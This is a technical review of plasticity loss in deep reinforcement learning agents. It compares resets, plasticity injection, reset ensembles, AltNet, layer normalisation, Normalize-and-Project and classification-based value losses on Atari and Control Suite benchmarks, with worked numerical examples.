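Because the new heads cancel for every input, the policy doesn't change at that moment. The agent makes the same change to its target network, so the bootstrapped targets don't change either. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. To diagnose an agent that has stopped improving, a researcher can apply the injection to a saved copy and compare the copy's progress with the original's.

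Four Atari games show the possible outcomes:

| Game | Without injection | With injection | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Stops improving | Final score doubles | The network lost plasticity by about 25 million frames |
| Space Invaders | Improves ever more slowly | Improves faster late in training | Lost plasticity matters from about 100 million frames |
| Assault | Stops near 2,800 points | No gain | Exploration is the obstacle |
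| Robotank | Keeps improving | No gain | No sign of lost plasticity |

In Assault, enemies appear only overhead until the score reaches about 2,800, then also come from the sides. The agent then has to shoot left and right, which it had learned was useless. Nikishin and colleagues noticed this only because the injection had failed and they looked for another cause.

They judged that injection brought a consistent improvement in 12 of 57 games, a minor one in 18, almost no change in 24, and some harm in 3, with three runs per game. Studies that each test only a few games could therefore easily disagree about whether agents lose plasticity. The average benefit was larger at higher replay ratios and learning rates, and smaller in larger networks.

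A positive result can still be explained in more than one way. The frozen heads make the network larger, and an agent with a larger network from the start reached a similar average score. The new head's task is also easier than a reset head's, because it only has to learn corrections to the old predictions. Resetting the optimiser's averages alone had little effect, so changes to the optimiser do not explain the gain.

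A negative result is harder to interpret. The agent may have nothing left to learn, as in a game it already plays well, or it may lack the right data. The damage could also be in the encoder, which keeps its old weights. Injecting the whole network would address damage there, but this version did worst of those tested because it had to relearn its features. Injection also doesn't reveal diverged value estimates, because it preserves them along with everything else the old head computes.

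Ma and colleagues also used plasticity injection to show that the value network is the bottleneck. This agrees with the DrQ experiments, where resetting only that network gave most of the benefit.

### The cost of starting again

On the humanoid-run task, every ordinary reset returned SAC to the performance of an untrained agent. In a simulator, relearning only takes extra time, but a physical robot would fall over or hit things until it relearned the task. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2022 and suggested training offline for a while after each reset.

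Kim and colleagues measured the danger of resets in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons, and each contact with a hazard counts as a cost. Resetting an agent designed to limit these costs raised its return slightly but greatly increased the costs during training, because the resets also erased its estimates of which states were dangerous.

Resets can also lower scores in the long run. In the Atari game Demon Attack, with four updates per step, Kim and colleagues' DQN scored 1,088 without resets and 356 with them. In Crazy Climber, the same resets raised the score from 16,028 to 25,072.

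Long runs show that resets depend on stored data. In the 57-game experiments, Double DQN trained for 200 million frames but stored only the latest 4 million. A reset after 50 million frames would leave it with only 8% of its experience to relearn from. Neither resets nor shrink and perturb significantly improved the agent, while injection raised the average score by about 20%. The best setting for shrink and perturb didn't shrink the weights at all and added only a little noise. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that, with such a small buffer, the agent could not recover quickly from a stronger change. On Atari 100k, by contrast, the buffer holds all of the agent's experience.

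### Keeping a trained network in control

Kim and colleagues' remedy for the drops is a reset ensemble. Several agents share a buffer and reset one at a time, at staggered intervals, so at least one of them has always trained for a while. At each step every agent proposes an action, and the value network that has gone longest without a reset rates the proposals. The chance of choosing action a_i is proportional to

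exp( β × Q(s, a_i) / max Q )

where max Q is the highest rating among the proposals. With two agents, ratings of 100 and 90, and β = 50, the agent picks the weaker action 0.7% of the time. With ratings of 100 and 99, it picks it 38% of the time.

Close ratings are common because one bad action in a long episode barely reduces the total reward if the agent acts well afterwards, so a freshly reset agent can still take control fairly often. Raising β to 300 reduces the 38% to under 5%, and this setting almost eliminated the drops on humanoid-run.

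The ensemble beat both plain SAC and ordinary resets on nine Control Suite tasks, even at low replay ratios. In a MiniGrid task with four rooms, it learned to reach the goal, while DQN failed both with and without ordinary resets. The ensemble did much worse on this task without resets, so having several agents was not enough. In Safety Gym, it earned higher returns than ordinary resets with a much lower safety cost, though its rule for choosing actions there also took predicted costs into account.

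*AltNet*, from December 2025, uses a stricter rule with only two networks. One acts while the other only trains on the shared buffer. After a fixed interval, the acting network is reset and becomes the passive one, and the other takes over. At a replay ratio of 1, they switch every 100,000 steps, so after the first reset, each network makes 100,000 updates before it acts.

The table shows the return averaged over the whole of training and over four Control Suite tasks, with ten runs per task:

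| Replay ratio | SAC | SAC with resets | Reset ensemble | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

This measure penalises the drops as well as slow learning. AltNet avoided the drops, while the reset ensemble still had sharp ones at a replay ratio of 1. But AltNet's lead over the ensemble is uncertain. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the eight combinations of task and replay ratio, both on the Cheetah task. The paper also reports two different scores for the ensemble on the Walker task at a ratio of 1, 457 in the statistical appendix and 643 in the main results.

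AltNet trains two networks, so it makes about twice as many updates per step as SAC at the same replay ratio. It is therefore fairer to compare AltNet at a ratio of 4 with SAC at a ratio of 8. In this comparison on the hopper-hop task, AltNet's return after 500,000 steps was 386 and SAC's was 294. Shrinking AltNet's two networks so that together they had as many weights as one SAC network made little difference, and using four networks brought no further gain.

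AltNet also helped PPO, which has no replay buffer. On the simulated ant, PPO's performance declined during 10 million steps, while AltNet reached nearly twice PPO's return and maintained it. AltNet's passive network learned from the data its twin was collecting, whereas ordinary resets caused PPO to collapse each time. But exploration may explain part of the result. This PPO agent learns the standard deviation σ of its actions, starting from 1, so a reset that includes σ widens exploration again. Grieco and colleagues found that keeping σ large can prevent the collapse by itself.

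### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of old weights with a series of prediction problems from the Atari game Up N Down. They saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames and computed the observed returns for states that each policy visited. They then trained networks to predict these returns for each policy in turn. A network that kept its weights took longer and longer to reduce its error on each new policy, while one that started afresh for each policy could fit the returns for all of them.

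This training used no bootstrapped targets, so feedback between value estimates and targets could not make the estimates diverge. The network's actions did not determine its data either, so exploration could not affect the result. The targets were the value functions of one agent as it improved at one game, rather than random targets. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence of loss of plasticity than any gain in an agent's score, although it covers only one game, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

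Stopping the resets midway helps test the primacy bias. When AltNet stopped resetting after 400,000 steps on quadruped-run, its performance declined, even though the remaining network had started training with a large buffer. Damage must have continued to build up long after the early experience. Cutting the buffer from a million transitions to 400,000 also lowered performance, and making both changes lowered it further. These runs don't show whether the later damage was lost plasticity or diverging value estimates.

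The best evidence that resets repair value divergence comes from agents that prevent it by other means. Unit-ball normalisation performed as well as resets on average, and resets barely helped Voelcker and colleagues' agent once it corrected its value estimates for unseen actions. In those Control Suite experiments, resets probably repaired the value estimates more than the network's ability to learn.

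Nobody seems to have compared resets with plasticity injection in SAC at a replay ratio of 32, where exploding values and lost plasticity are both plausible. A researcher could save some agents whose values had exploded and some whose values had not, then continue training three copies of each, one unchanged, one with its value network reset, and one with plasticity injection. If inflated values are the obstacle, only the reset should let the first group recover. If the weights have lost plasticity, injection should help the second group as much as a reset does.

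To measure how much exploration contributes, all the copies should first learn from the same recorded data. A second run, in which each copy collects its own data, would show how much of the gain depends on the data a reset agent collects. Another useful test would train a copy that never resets on the reset agent's data. If that copy also recovered, its old weights could still learn and it had lacked better data.

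## Do normalisation and larger networks remove the problem?

Layer normalisation may prevent much of the training damage that resets repair afterwards. In the April 2026 revision of their survey, Klein and colleagues list six published methods that combine remedies for lost plasticity. Layer normalisation is the most common remedy, used in four of the six. But all four also use others, such as resets or weight decay, which suggests that their designers did not find normalisation sufficient.

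### What layer normalisation does

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's preactivations separately for each input:

new a_i = γ_i × (a_i − m) / s + β_i

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the preactivations across the layer's units. For each unit i, the network learns a scale γ_i and an offset β_i, which usually start at 1 and 0.

Suppose a sudden change of targets has pushed the preactivations in a layer of four ReLUs down to −9, −7, −5 and −3. Without normalisation, all four units output zero and pass back no gradient. Normalisation subtracts the mean of −6 and divides by the standard deviation of about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so two of the units stay active. It therefore cancels any shift that affects the whole layer equally. But a single unit can still output zero for every state if its preactivation is always below the layer's average.

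Even that unit has a chance to recover, as Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, prove. They use a simpler version that divides the preactivations h by their overall length. If unit j is active, its output then changes with the preactivation of unit i at the rate

−h_i h_j / ‖h‖³

which is not zero even if unit i is off. Take two units with preactivations of −3 and 4. Their length is 5, so the normalised values are −0.6 and 0.8, and the first ReLU outputs zero. If the first preactivation rises to −2, the length falls to 4.47 and the second unit's output rises from 0.8 to 0.89. The silent unit affects the output through the shared length, so a gradient reaches its weights. This gradient is small, but Adam rescales small gradients into steps of ordinary size. The effect disappears if the normalisation comes after the ReLU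 instead of before it.

Researchers disagree about which of these effects matters most. Klein and colleagues report evidence from experiments with transformers, the networks behind most language models, that the benefit comes from the extra gradients rather than the steadier activations.

### Layer normalisation against other remedies

Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared several remedies on the image tasks they had used to test possible causes of lost plasticity. They trained DQN agents for 100,000 steps with four kinds of network: fully connected, convolutional, residual, and a small transformer. Then they measured how much worse each network had become at fitting new random targets.

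Of the methods compared, layer normalisation and predicting values as probabilities over a grid preserved the most plasticity. Methods that perturbed or penalised the weights generally helped less. However, the probability outputs made the learned policy unstable in several cases and needed quite different optimiser settings. The comparison was a poor test of resets because it reset the last layer at every target-network update, far more often than usual.

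Lyle and colleagues explain the result by saying that normalisation makes the loss smoother and therefore easier to descend. But smoothness can't be the only thing that matters. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari 100k experiment with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that searches for flat regions of the loss. SAM greatly reduced sharpness, but resets still led to higher scores, even though they left the loss much sharper.

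Lyle and colleagues then added layer normalisation after each hidden layer of Double DQN, changed nothing else, and trained the agent on 57 Atari games with three runs per game. Performance improved across the benchmark. They do not firmly attribute the gain to plasticity, but in many of the games that improved a lot, the original network had badly conditioned curvature or gradients that overlapped strongly between states. This overlap also tended to be lower where normalisation helped.

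### Adding weight decay

Layer normalisation steadies the preactivations but lets the weights keep growing, so in their 2024 study of the separate mechanisms of plasticity loss, Lyle and colleagues combined it with a small L2 penalty on the weights. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 images for 1.5 million steps and changed the task every 75,000 steps. Some changes affected every image, others affected only half, and in one version the dataset grew one class at a time. Accuracy tended to rise over the 20 tasks, so the networks had kept their plasticity and learned something useful for later tasks.

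The researchers also tried replacing the L2 penalty in the normalised networks with other remedies, including InFeR and an optimiser that takes curvature into account. Some helped on particular tasks, but none consistently beat normalisation with the L2 penalty.

The combination did not work on Atari, where the L2 penalty interfered with learning. Lyle and colleagues therefore used layer normalisation alone when they tested Rainbow and C51, a DQN variant that predicts probabilities over 51 possible returns. Both agents improved consistently but modestly across the 57 games. Layer normalisation also improved SAC on almost every Control Suite task, with an especially large gain on the simulated humanoid.

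The penalty preserves plasticity well in image classification but harms an Atari agent. A likely reason is that the size of a normalised network's weights controls how fast it learns.

### Why growing weights slow a normalised network

Let θ be the weights that feed a normalised layer. Multiplying them all by a positive number c multiplies the mean and the standard deviation of the preactivations by c too, so the layer's output does not change. The loss L therefore satisfies

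L(cθ) = L(θ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

c ∇L(cθ) = ∇L(θ), so ∇L(cθ) = ∇L(θ) / c

If the weights become c times longer, the gradient becomes c times shorter. A plain gradient step shrinks by the same factor, and it also has to turn a vector that is c times longer. The step relative to the weights is therefore c² times smaller. For a learning rate η, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues define the effective learning rate as

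η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and η / ‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam

The second formula has no square because the length of an Adam step hardly depends on the length of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, growth from length 1 to length 10 has the following effect:

| | Weights of length 1 | Weights of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Length of a plain gradient step | 0.05 | 0.005 |
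| Plain step relative to the weights | 5% | 0.05% |
| Adam-like step of length 0.05, relative to the weights | 5% | 0.5% |

Plain gradient descent also makes the weights grow. Since scaling the weights does not change the loss, the gradient has no component along them and every step is perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

(new length)² = (old length)² + (step length)²

so the weights can only get longer unless something such as weight decay shortens them.

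Lyle and colleagues showed the consequences by training convolutional networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 images and replacing the labels 500 times. As the weights grew, the gradients of the outputs grew to unstable sizes in a network without normalisation and shrank in a normalised one. Both networks got worse at learning new labels, the first because training became unstable and the second because it became too slow.

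They then shortened the normalised network's weights to their original length after every task, without changing their direction. This left every output the same, but the network now learned each new set of labels as well as a newly initialised network did. In this setting, the length of the weights accounted for the loss of plasticity that remained after normalisation.

### Atari agents need the rate to fall

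Lyle and colleagues turned this into a general method, Normalize-and-Project (NaP). It places layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial length, so that the effective learning rate is the one the experimenter sets.

On long sequences of random labels, remedies such as shrink and perturb, L2 penalties and leaky ReLUs gave very different results in ordinary networks, but most gave nearly the same results in networks that used NaP. Several of these methods may therefore have helped mainly by controlling quantities that NaP controls directly.

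On Atari, however, Rainbow with NaP and a constant learning rate often did worse than Rainbow with unconstrained weights, and in some games it did not improve at all. Without NaP, the weights grew during training, which lowered the effective learning rate, and the agent had depended on this implicit learning-rate decay.

When Lyle and colleagues replaced the implicit learning-rate decay with an explicit schedule that lowered the rate linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, NaP outperformed Rainbow, with or without layer normalisation, over the 57 games. Changing the final rate often changed when the scores rose, as if the agent could master some part of the game only once the rate was low enough. This would explain the trouble with weight decay on Atari, because keeping the weights small keeps the effective rate too high for the agent to learn fine differences in value.

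A learning rate that suits the end of one game is too low for the start of the next. To test this, Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten games in turn, for 20 million frames each, then repeated the sequence. The second time through, Rainbow learned poorly both with and without layer normalisation, while the NaP agent learned about as well as a new network. But they restarted the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule whenever the game changed. An agent that plays only one game has no change of game to show when to restart, although its targets change throughout training.

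### Raising the rate to replace old features

A higher effective learning rate may also help a network replace features that no longer suit its task. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* studies this through grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly. Researchers usually attribute the delay to the time the network takes to replace its initial features with ones that capture the rule behind the examples.

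The researchers trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 117 from a fifth of the possible sums. Nearly all the networks memorised the examples within about 1,000 steps. Networks whose weights could change length needed strong weight decay to generalise consistently, but those whose weights stayed at a fixed length generalised quickly without it. Generalisation therefore seems to depend on the size of the updates relative to the weights, rather than on the length of the weights alone. Raising the learning rate could trigger generalisation even after several hundred thousand steps at a low rate, if the increase was large enough to change the features.

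On this task, adding layer normalisation to the transformer stopped networks with fixed-length weights from generalising. The normalisation made the inputs to the attention layer very large, and weights of fixed length could not shrink to compensate. Decaying the normalisation layers' learned scales solved the problem.

The same approach worked on the warm-start problem that Ash and Adams described. Networks trained first on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on the whole dataset all ended with the same test accuracy if they kept their weights at a fixed length and raised the learning rate again at the start of the second stage. Without the fixed length, updates of similar size changed the features less.

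In Atari, the benefit of cycling the learning rate, or repeatedly raising and lowering it, depended on the replay ratio. With one update every four steps, a Rainbow agent with a cycled learning rate did better in most games than one with resets, and it recovered faster after each rise than the other agent did after a reset. But lowering the rate once worked about as well. With one update per step, cycling helped DQN in several games but made it unstable in others, such as Seaquest. The best schedule cycled the rate during the first 40 million frames and then kept it low, which greatly improved both DQN and Rainbow. This fits the earlier evidence that high replay ratios do much of their harm early in training.

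### Sixty-four versions of SAC

Most studies add one remedy to one agent, so they can't show whether normalisation makes the other remedies unnecessary. Nauman and colleagues combined them systematically. Each version of SAC used at most one method from each of three groups:

- **Corrections to the value estimates:** the lower of two estimates, or one of two adaptive schemes.
- **General regularisers:** layer normalisation, weight decay, or spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value.
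- **Plasticity remedies:** full resets, CReLU or SAM.

Each group has four choices, including using none, which gives 64 versions. Nauman and colleagues ran each version ten times on seven Control Suite tasks and seven MetaWorld tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects, at replay ratios of 2 and 16.

Layer normalisation was essential on the two dog tasks and among the best methods on the other Control Suite tasks, but it did very badly on MetaWorld. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser on MetaWorld and helped moderately on the Control Suite. Both methods reduced value overestimation more than the corrections designed for that purpose. Adding such a correction to an agent that already used a general regulariser or resets often lowered its score.

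Resets were still useful alongside normalisation. At a replay ratio of 16, full resets were the most reliable single remedy across the two benchmarks, and layer normalisation with resets clearly beat every other pairing on the dog tasks. Weight decay did little by itself but worked well with resets.

Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 50 remedies and concluded that general regularisers tend to outperform methods designed to preserve plasticity. They advise practitioners to start with layer or spectral normalisation and add soft resets if those are not enough. This ranking is a judgement based on separate studies, because researchers measure plasticity in too many different ways for a systematic meta-analysis. Nauman and colleagues' results are a major exception to it, because full resets, which researchers introduced to deep reinforcement learning to counter the primacy bias, were very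 reliable at the high replay ratio.

The survey's case is stronger for value divergence. In Baird's counterexample, a tiny task from the 1990s, TD learning diverges even though an accurate solution exists. In recent work cited by Klein and colleagues, layer normalisation with an L2 penalty stabilised training on this task. Other agents replace the target network with layer or batch normalisation and perform as well or better.

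### Does width help by itself?

A wider network has more units, so it might keep learning even if some of them fail. Lyle and colleagues tested this on their image tasks by widening the networks until the largest convolutional network was too big for one graphics processor. Wider networks lost less plasticity for several combinations of network and dataset, but even the largest lost some.

They infer that plasticity is unlikely to limit a very large network on a simple task. The task's simplicity matters, because fully connected networks, which are poorly suited to images, still lost the ability to fit new targets on CIFAR-10. Dohare and colleagues' widest networks also declined, as did the language models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained.

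Enlarging an agent's network can also create new problems. Klein and colleagues report that deeper networks in continuous control have exploding gradients unless the agent uses regularisation. The benefit of a larger network may not come from its extra weights. One method they review gradually removes the least important connections, which improves both the agent's performance and its ability to use a larger network.

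### Predicting values by classification

Large networks train more easily on classification than on regression, which may be one reason value networks have been hard to enlarge. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother and colleagues train value networks to predict probabilities over a grid of values, as Lyle and colleagues did in their image tasks. Klein and colleagues report gains in sample efficiency, robustness to noise and feature quality.

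The preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over several grid points according to a bell curve. On a grid of whole numbers with a standard deviation of 0.75, a target of 7.25 becomes a probability of about 47% on 7, 32% on 8, 15% on 6 and 5% on 9. Nearby values get similar probabilities, so the network can use their order.

The change also limits the gradients. With a squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is twice the error, so an error of 100 gives a gradient of 200. With a classification loss, the gradient for each output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which never exceeds 1 in size. Large values therefore can't produce the huge updates that make weights grow.

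Classification can also cause problems. When Lyle and colleagues set the discount to zero in their image task, networks trained with the classification loss lost plasticity. Their predictions had become so confident that a new target caused a sudden jump in the loss. Mixing a little uniform probability into every target reduced the problem. Klein and colleagues note that squared error does much better than classification in the Atari games Phoenix and Alien, and that nobody has a good theory of when each loss is preferable.

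A classification loss changes how the network represents the target, but a Q-learning agent still calculates that target partly from the network's own value estimate for the next state.

### Architectures built for scale

Recent large networks for reinforcement learning combine normalisation with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that gradients can pass around the block. BRO and SimBa, two designs that Klein and colleagues review, both use stacks of normalised residual blocks in SAC's value network. SimBa also normalises the observations but otherwise leaves the algorithm unchanged. BRO adds weight decay, a more exploratory policy, a value network that predicts a range of returns, and full resets, which periodically discard its weights. It was still using these resets when it set a record for continuous control from state variables.

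*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee et al., 2025) introduces SimbaV2, SimBa's successor, which stops weights from growing by keeping weights and features at a fixed length. SimbaV2 also predicts values as probability distributions, so it combines the main ideas behind NaP and *Stop Regressing*. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep RL* (2025) attributes poor scaling to gradients that weaken or become unstable as the targets change. It proposes extra skip connections and an optimiser that uses curvature information.

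The deepest networks come from a method that doesn't bootstrap. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Javali and colleagues train agents to reach given goals with networks of up to 1,024 layers. Given a state and action, the value network learns to pick out the state that followed later in the same episode from a set that also contains states from other episodes. The correct answer comes from recorded experience rather than the network's own estimate.

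| Approach | Main source of stability | Does the value network bootstrap? |
|---|---|---|
| *Stop Regressing* | Classification loss | Yes |
| BRO | Layer normalisation, weight decay, resets | Yes |
| SimBa | Layer normalisation, normalised observations | Yes |
| SimbaV2 | Weights and features of fixed length | Yes |
| *Stable Gradients* | Skip connections, curvature-aware optimiser | Yes |
| *1000 Layer Networks* | Classification of future states, layer normalisation | No |

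Agents that bootstrap can use larger networks than DQN's. But the success of the 1,000-layer networks is little evidence of whether equally deep networks could learn from bootstrapped targets. It doesn't test learning from fixed data either, because the agent's policy and the future states that the network has to recognise both keep changing.

### Normalised networks in 2026

Normalisation does not seem to have solved the problem, since other remedies can still help normalised agents. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* improved one such agent, SAC with the SimBa design, by sampling recent data more often, though this gain may have causes other than plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets worked better without layer normalisation than with it at every level of observation noise.

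*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (November 2026) removes that doubt, though its experiment is supervised and involves no agent. It trained normalised networks on long sequences of tasks. With layer normalisation, the network lost 17.8 points on Continual ImageNet, in all ten runs. Adding a centring step removed almost all of this loss, but on MNIST with scrambled pixels it reduced the loss only from 10.5 points to 8.8. Batch normalisation, which computes averages over a batch of inputs instead of over the units of a layer, did not prevent losses on either sequence.

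Such unrelated tasks may exaggerate the losses an agent would suffer, but they show that layer normalisation is not guaranteed to work in general, and that an addition that works on one sequence of tasks can fail on another.

Comparing such results would be easier if researchers agreed on what to measure. Klein and colleagues propose that researchers routinely report three indirect measurements: the size of the weights, the size of the gradients, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They leave out rank and dormant units, which they regard as later effects of optimisation problems.

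These measurements take less computation than training a copy of the network on new targets, but their interpretation depends on both normalisation and the task. In the experiment with 500 sets of random labels, gradients grew as the ordinary network lost plasticity but shrank as the normalised one did. In Nauman and colleagues' experiments, larger gradients correlated with lower returns on the dog tasks but with higher returns on the other Control Suite tasks.
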